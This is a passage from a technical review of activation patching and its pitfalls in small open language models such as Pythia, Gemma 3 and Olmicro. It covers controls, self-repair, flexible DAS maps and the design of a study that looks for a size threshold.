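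Only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed, which is the opposite of what we would expect if patching only worked above a certain size. But replacing the coordinate changed the model's state about three times as much as the scrambled control did, and twelve times as much as the random one. If the effect grew in proportion to the size of the edit, the controls would produce about 37% and 8% of it, both below the 50% limit. The difference in edit size could explain why the model passed.

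Erasing the coordinate in the same model was a fairer comparison, because the real and control edits were about the same size. It had an effect of 0.0018 on a preliminary set of questions, but −0.0006 on the final test, which was not distinguishable from zero. Eftekharizadeh accepts the pass under the rules fixed in advance, but doesn't treat it as clear evidence that the explanation uses the cue. The design is also ambiguous because changing the cue changes whether the expert agrees with the answer that the model has to explain, so an effect could come from the agreement and not from the particular option.

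In Llama-3.2-3B, whether the patch appeared to succeed depended on the control. The real direction had a larger effect than the random one, so a study with only the random control would have reported a success. But the scrambled direction, which produced edits of about the same size as the real one, reproduced most of the real direction's effect.

### Directions that create an effect

As Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-coordinate example showed, a subspace patch can change the output through a coordinate that doesn't differ between the prompts. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how such a patch can look like a complete success in a network with three hidden units. Given a number x, the units take the values x, 0 and x, and the output is

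output = 2 × second unit + third unit

The network therefore outputs x, and the third unit carries it. The first unit also contains x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in the state for 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first and second units. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the output we would expect if the direction carried the number, but the patch produced it by using the difference in the first unit to activate the second, which plays no part in a normal run.

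Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small and found a direction inside an MLP that seemed to encode the order of the names. Wang and colleagues' earlier analysis had found no significant contribution from that MLP. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests of its role in the circuit, and they argue that patches there are less likely to mislead.

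MLPs are prone to this problem because they have more neurons than output dimensions. In Pythia-160M, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the directions among its neurons don't affect the output. The proportion is the same in Pythia-410M, which has 4,096 neurons and 1,024 output dimensions per MLP. Directions like the first unit in the example should therefore be about as common in the small model as in the larger one.

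Makelov and colleagues detect such cases by removing the part of a direction that has no effect on the next step and patching along the rest. If the patch no longer has an effect, the original direction probably depended on the part they removed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information, and argue that the test can reject a valid direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit clearly carries the number, but when they removed the ignored part of its direction and patched 5 into 1, the output was only 1.8, a fifth of the full change.

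This figure depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If we restore its length, as an ordinary subspace patch requires, the output is 5. But the misleading direction also gives 5 after the same rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction among the hidden units and both patches reduce to it. So the test still can't distinguish the sound direction from the misleading one in this network. It may be more informative in a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of dimensions.

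The dispute is partly about how to measure a patch's effect. Wu, Geiger and colleagues point out that the MLP patches in GPT-2 small had an IIA of 0.0% to 4.2%, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much a patch reduced the logit difference. The unpatched difference averages about 3.5, so a patch could remove 60% of it and still leave the original answer ahead by 1.4, which would count as a failure under IIA. The low IIA shows that the patches rarely changed the answer, but they may still have had a substantial effect on the logits.

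### States the model doesn't normally produce

Grant and colleagues found that several kinds of patch produce unnatural states, and they give a simple geometric example of how this happens. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, and two of those states are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate of the first state into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre. They prove that for nearly any shape except a box aligned with the axes, some combinations will fall outside it.

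Whether the unusual part of the patched state matters depends on the later layers and on what the researcher concludes from the patch. If the later layers don't use that part, it can't affect the output. If they do, the patch may activate a pathway that normal text never uses, and the model can still give the answer the researcher predicted. In that case, the patch shows that the edited state can produce the answer, but not how the model usually produces it.

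Patching can also put a model into an unnatural state that later layers may handle badly, which can make a working representation look absent. Grant and colleagues made patched states more natural in a 7-billion-parameter model by adding a penalty to DAS for straying from natural states. The patches remained equally accurate, so they didn't need the unnatural states to work in that experiment.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

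Standard DAS rotates the model's coordinates and then swaps some of them between runs. A researcher could replace the rotation with a more flexible transformation, in case the model stores a variable along a curve. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small reversible neural networks, which can stretch and bend the space of states as well as rotate it.

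The experiments used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for indirect object identification. The algorithm records the order in which the names appear, then uses this record to choose the answer. If a model implements this algorithm, swapping the right part of its state between two runs should switch the name it predicts.

With the flexible transformation, the swaps worked almost perfectly at every size, even in models with random weights. They also worked in the trained 31M and 70M models, which can't do the task, though less accurately than in the random versions. Since models with random weights have learned nothing about names or sentences, the transformation itself must have learned to arrange the state so that the remaining layers produce the required answer.

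Snapshots of Pythia-410M show how much the conclusion depends on the method. The model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. With an ordinary rotation, IIA improved along with the model's accuracy and approached 100% only at the end of training. With an eight-layer reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect throughout, even before training began. The rotation results suggest that patching depends on what the model has learned, but the more flexible reversible network makes patching appear to work even when the model hasn't learned the task.

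Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently flexible transformation can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof doesn't show that a researcher could learn such a transformation from limited data or that it would work on new prompts. But in their experiments, the method succeeded on held-out prompts even in models that couldn't do the task, a case the proof doesn't cover.

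A perfect score in a small model is weak evidence if the patching method is very flexible. Fitting the same transformation to a model of the same size with random weights gives a useful baseline. Arora and colleagues' tasks with arbitrary answers serve a similar purpose for DAS.

### Self-repair

Patching a single component can also have a misleadingly small effect, in large models as well as small ones, because later components sometimes compensate when a researcher removes or corrupts an earlier one. The backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit were the first known example of this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) observed it for whole attention layers when a model recalled facts.

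Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by replacing the output of one attention head at a time with its output on unrelated text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect, the amount it adds to that logit without going through other components. If a head adds 0.5 directly but replacing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3.

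Part of this compensation is a side effect of the model's arithmetic. Before calculating the logits, the model rescales the residual-stream vector according to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it shortens the vector enough to enlarge the rest by 2%. The new logit is

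(10 − 0.5) × 1.02 = 9.69

so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they consider the figure a rough guide because the results vary so much between tokens.

Other self-repair comes from components that normally counteract an earlier one. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Restoring the head would raise the logit by only 0.3, so patching in either direction can hide the head's importance. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads of this kind account for 39% of the self-repair that occurs when GPT-2 small's name-mover heads are removed.

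There is little evidence on how self-repair changes with model size. Rushing and Nanda found it in models ranging from GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M to Llama-7B but describe no trend. Self-repair might increase with size, because a larger model has more components that could compensate for a removed head, but their results don't establish this. The amount of self-repair also varies greatly between heads in the same model, and on some tokens removing a head improves the prediction.

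Self-repair is usually incomplete, so patching can still identify the most important heads, though it may miss borderline ones. Self-repair could also make a computation look more spread out than it is. On the number-comparison task, for example, the low scores for single heads in Gemma-2-9B might partly reflect compensation by later heads. Patching several heads together would help test this. If the combined effect were much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the heads would probably be compensating for one another.

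## Applying patching to small open models

A researcher may patch a small model to understand that model or to learn about larger ones. A sound experiment on the small model is enough for the first aim. Drawing conclusions about larger models also requires evidence that they work in the same way, which experiments on the small model can't provide, however careful they are.

Much interpretability research is done on small models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) surveys 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Zhang and Nanda, whose recommendations are the standard advice on patching, also tested them only on small models, with up to 6 billion parameters.

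### Checking a result in one model

It helps to begin with tests that a working experiment should pass easily, because a failure then has few possible causes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, likewise recommend copying whole residual-stream states before trying single components. A full check has four steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy and logit difference on both prompts of each pair. If it does no better than guessing, a failed patch reveals nothing about patching, and the researcher needs an easier task or a more capable model.
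2. Copy the states at every position of one layer, using prompts of equal length. In a standard transformer of any size, the patched run should give the source run's answer. If it doesn't, the code is probably wrong or the tokens don't line up.
3. Copy the whole state at one position, and repeat this at every layer. If no layer changes the answer, several positions may share the information, so the next test is to copy them together. Until that fails too, the result only rules out a single position.
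4. Narrow the patch to attention heads, MLPs, directions or SAE features, with a control that changes the state by the same amount. If these patches fail where the whole state succeeded, the model has the information, but the chosen parts don't isolate it.

Chen and colleagues' experiment on Pythia-70M would have stopped at the first step. EleutherAI's model page, *Pythia-70M*, lists a score of 0.3% on GSM8K with five worked examples in the prompt, or about 4 of the 1,319 test problems. It also lists 25.9% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 51.5% on WinoGrande, which has two, so the model scores close to chance on both.

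Small models do better on some other tests. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found that Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters all beat guessing on easy science questions and on predicting the last word of a passage. Researchers can use patching to study how small models do tasks like these, or the grammar tasks that Arora and colleagues used.

In the third step, a researcher comparing models should report each layer's relative depth as well as its number. Testing every layer of a six-layer model takes little compute.

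In the fourth step, copying activations in only one direction can miss a component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron raises the score of "Prize" only if it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt is two random words, restoring the head's output does nothing because "Peace" is still missing, so copying from the clean run into the corrupted run finds only the neuron. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean run finds the head, the neuron and both words, because corrupting any of them stops the circuit from producing "Prize".

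Once researchers have identified the important components, they can use path patching to test how those components connect. An ordinary patch affects every later component that uses the copied activation, while a path patch changes only what one chosen component receives. Path patching can therefore show whether a head affects the answer directly or through another head.

The layer where an effect appears can also depend on the measure. Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 medium on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and plotted several measures for the same patches. The rank of the correct answer jumped at about layer 15, while its probability jumped at about layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. They recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when the results conflict.

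They also suggest using narrow sets of prompts to find components and wider ones to confirm a circuit. Even a confirmed circuit may include unnecessary components. To check for these, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) suggests removing each component in turn and checking that the circuit gets worse. This test matters most for large circuits, such as the one for copying in Pythia-70M.

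Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared standards for auditing such experiments. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

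### One training run or a whole size

A sound result in Pythia-160M might still be specific to one training run. Biderman and colleagues trained each Pythia model once, because they estimated that 25 runs of each would cost about $10 million. Van der Wal and colleagues later added nine runs for each of the five smallest sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with different starting weights and a different order of training text.

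The runs often disagreed on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. By the end of training it was about 0.5. If two runs would agree on 25% of questions by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. A researcher who patches only questions that the model answers correctly would therefore have to drop many of one run's questions when patching another run.

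Average accuracy and the main phases of learning were much more consistent. The two exceptions were runs 3 and 4 of the 410M model, where the training error suddenly spiked. A study of typical models should report these runs separately. For the 160M size, EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* also lists three runs that changed only the order of the text and three that changed only the starting weights, so a researcher can test which of the two affects a circuit.

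### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a law based on the idea that small models can stand in for large ones. Any developer that releases a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time, would also have to release a small "analog model" within one to three months. The analog would have a similar architecture and 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The developer would train it on the same data, then distil the large model into it. Outside researchers could look for safety problems and fixes in the analog, and the developer could apply their findings to the original.

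A threshold between Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B would hardly affect this proposal, because any model with more than 560 billion parameters would have an analog larger than Pythia-2.8B. The proposal depends on whether internal mechanisms change between the analog and a model 20 to 200 times its size.

Upadhyay and colleagues give two main reasons to expect that they don't. The first is that models develop more similar representations as they grow, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts, so an intervention found in the analog should have a counterpart in the original. But Huh and colleagues found the greatest similarity among the strongest models, and an analog is weaker than its original by design. Shared training data and distillation should make the two more similar, but we would have to measure by how much.

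Upadhyay and colleagues cite experiments that moved steering vectors between models. In one, a vector from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model suppressed a planted bad behaviour. After translation, it also worked in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, where it cut the behaviour from almost 100% of trials to under 5%. Another experiment moved vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion.

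These experiments cover at most an eightfold difference in size, and they test steering, which can succeed where patching fails. Fitting the translation also requires access to the internals of both models, so an outside researcher could find a useful vector in the analog, but only the developer could move it into a closed model and check that it worked.

Second, Upadhyay and colleagues argue that abilities improve smoothly and predictably with size, so the effects of an intervention should be predictable too. However, request-patching fails in large models on patterns of random letters, which suggests that two models can reach similar scores by different mechanisms. Establishing a trend also requires models of several sizes, but the proposal requires only one analog per frontier model.

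Upadhyay and colleagues accept that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models and that research on transfer is at an early stage. They also discuss the risks that analogs could reveal trade secrets, compete with the original or help people misuse it. The risk of misuse grows if their main argument is right, because attacks developed on the analog might transfer to the original as well as safety fixes do. They propose security tests before release and limits on the analog's abilities.

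Upadhyay and colleagues' cost estimate looks too low for a model trained on the same data as the original. They put the total for an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier training budget. That total includes 5,700 GPU-hours of initial training, which is enough for about 170 billion tokens if each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second and training takes six operations per parameter per token. *OLMo 2* from Ai2 reports training a model with 7 billion parameters on up to 5 trillion tokens. Training the analog on that much text would cost about $2 million at the same price, which is still only about 2% of the frontier budget they assume.

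### A range of capability

A different view, held informally and without consensus, is that interpretability works best on models of intermediate capability, starting at about the level of GPT-2. Less capable models may be so primitive that researchers' intuitions about how they solve a task are wrong, and findings from them may not generalise to larger models.

The upper bound comes partly from cost, since large models need more computing power and larger SAEs. Wider vectors also have room for far more features. If N random directions in d dimensions must all overlap by less than ε, a standard calculation shows that they can whenever

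N < e^(ε²d/4)

For ε = 0.3, that allows about 100,000 directions at Pythia-70M's width of 512 and about 10²⁵ at Pythia-2.8B's width of 2,560. Pythia-2.8B won't learn anywhere near 10²⁵ features, so its width isn't the main limit on how many it can have.

Patching itself can work in very small models. Researchers used it to find a small circuit for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, which is smaller than any GPT-2 model. The lower bound applies more to the hypotheses a researcher brings to a weak model and the lessons they draw from it. The bound depends on capability, so better training could bring a model above it without adding parameters.

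### A study that could find a threshold

Finding a threshold would require running the same experiment in all six Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The table gives the layers, numbered from 1, after which to copy the state so that the depths match as closely as possible. It also shows how many standard training runs are available.

| Model | Layers | A third | Half | Two-thirds | Five-sixths | Runs |
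|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 160M | 12 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 410M | 24 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 1 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 11 | 16 | 21 | 27 | 1 |

All six models must be able to do the task. Subject–verb agreement is a reasonable first choice, but the study should add a task that depends on meaning. When van der Wal and colleagues trained probes on the five smallest Pythia sizes, models above and below 100 million parameters encoded grammar about equally efficiently. On tasks such as recognising names and sentiment, the models above 100 million were more efficient by 5 to 10 percentage points. Probes don't show which information a model uses, and the larger models also have more layers, but this is a good place to look for a change.

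Training snapshots can help separate size from ability. A researcher could find an early snapshot of Pythia-2.8B that is only as accurate as the finished 70M model, then patch both. If patching worked in the early snapshot but not in the small model, ability alone couldn't explain the difference. Accuracy fell later in training at every size that van der Wal and colleagues tested except 410M, so a small model's last snapshot isn't always its best.

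The number of prompt pairs depends on how small a difference the study needs to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing success rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If IIA is 0.5 in one model and 0.6 in another, the number of pairs needed per model is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385. Detecting half that difference, 0.5 against 0.55, takes about 1,560. Comparing each of the six models with the next one up means running five tests, and a strict correction for multiple tests raises the first number from 385 to about 573.

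Some pairs will drop out because the model gets one of the prompts wrong. If a model answers 77% of prompts correctly, and its errors are independent, it will get both prompts right in 59% of pairs. The researcher would then have to start with about 650 pairs to keep 385. The main comparison should use only pairs that all six models answer correctly, so that every model is tested on the same pairs.

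Adding prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose the IIA of models of a given size varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05. With one run of each size, the difference between two sizes has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.10 would not be convincing even with a million prompt pairs. Above 410 million parameters, the best substitute for more runs is the second version of each Pythia model, which EleutherAI trained on the same text with duplicates removed. The two versions differ in data as well as training run, but a real threshold should appear in both.

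The researcher can then compare a step with a smooth curve. In this made-up example, the curve rises by the same amount each time the number of non-embedding parameters doubles, and it gives the same scores as the step for the models that Chen and colleagues compared.

| | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1.0B | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step between 160M and 410M | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
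| Smooth rise | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The two curves differ most at 160M and 410M, where ten runs of each model are available. Even with a clear step between them, the score could still rise smoothly over that range, because Pythia-410M has about 3.6 times as many non-embedding parameters as Pythia-160M. Training a few models of intermediate size would settle this. The step should appear in the logit difference as well as in IIA.

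### Available models and SAEs

A threshold found in Pythia would need to be confirmed in a second model family. The main candidates start at larger sizes, so they cannot be used to test the range between 70 and 160 million parameters.

| Family | Sizes | Main limit for this purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M, 1.0B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | Few runs above 410M |
| Olmicro | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B, 2.7B | Attention in only a fifth of the layers |
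| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | Nothing below 1B |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B, 32B | Nothing below 0.6B |
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Nothing between 270M and 1B |

Pythia remains the best choice for a first study because of its shared training data and many snapshots. But its models work only in English, were not trained to follow instructions, and are poorly suited to research on multi-step reasoning.

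Olmicro is the closest match to Pythia in size. The research institute Ai2 released it in November 2026, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents it as a way to study how language models learn while using little computing power. *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), from the Japanese news site oaoage, reports that the release includes the training data and 1,707 snapshots. The model has one ordinary attention layer after every four recurrent layers, which carry a running summary of the text forward. Most of its layers therefore have no ordinary attention heads to patch, so a comparison with Pythia should copy whole residual-stream states.

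Olmicro could also provide a fairer test of Chen and colleagues' original idea. Its 2.7B model, which is almost the same size as Pythia-2.8B, solved 37.4% of the competition maths problems in MATH-500 before reinforcement learning and 77.3% after it. Researchers could therefore patch states from written reasoning in a model of that size that can solve a good share of the problems. They would need to check the smaller Olmicro models' accuracy before comparing them.

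The other families suit questions about larger models. The three largest OLMo 2 models were trained on different amounts of text, up to 5 trillion tokens for the 7B and 13B models and 6 trillion for the 32B model. Olmo 3, their successor, is less useful for comparing sizes because Ai2 (2025) lists only 7B and 32B versions. Within any of these families, a researcher should also check whether the developer made the small models by pruning or distilling larger ones.

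Gemma 3 has an unusually complete set of SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides them for every layer of all five model sizes, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. The choice of SAEs is widest at four depths, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. These are layers 5, 9, 12 and 15 in the 270M model and layers 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the 27B model, counting from 0.

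McDougall and colleagues made two choices that avoid problems in Chen and colleagues' experiment. They provided ready-made SAEs, so a researcher can encode both runs with the same SAE and the features match. They also started each SAE for an instruction-tuned model from the base model's SAE, which makes it easier to compare features before and after instruction tuning.

The SAEs still don't make the five sizes directly comparable. The standard dictionaries have about 16,000 or 256,000 features at every model size. If larger models have more features, a dictionary of the same size will miss a greater share of them. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs introduce errors and leave some features out, and that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure an SAE's quality. Researchers therefore need to test each size by encoding and decoding a state without changing it.

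The collection also includes transcoders, which imitate an MLP's computation using a small number of active features. Transcoders that span all the layers help researchers trace circuits from one layer to the next, but they exist only for the 270M and 1B models, so the small models have better tools for this kind of analysis than the large ones.
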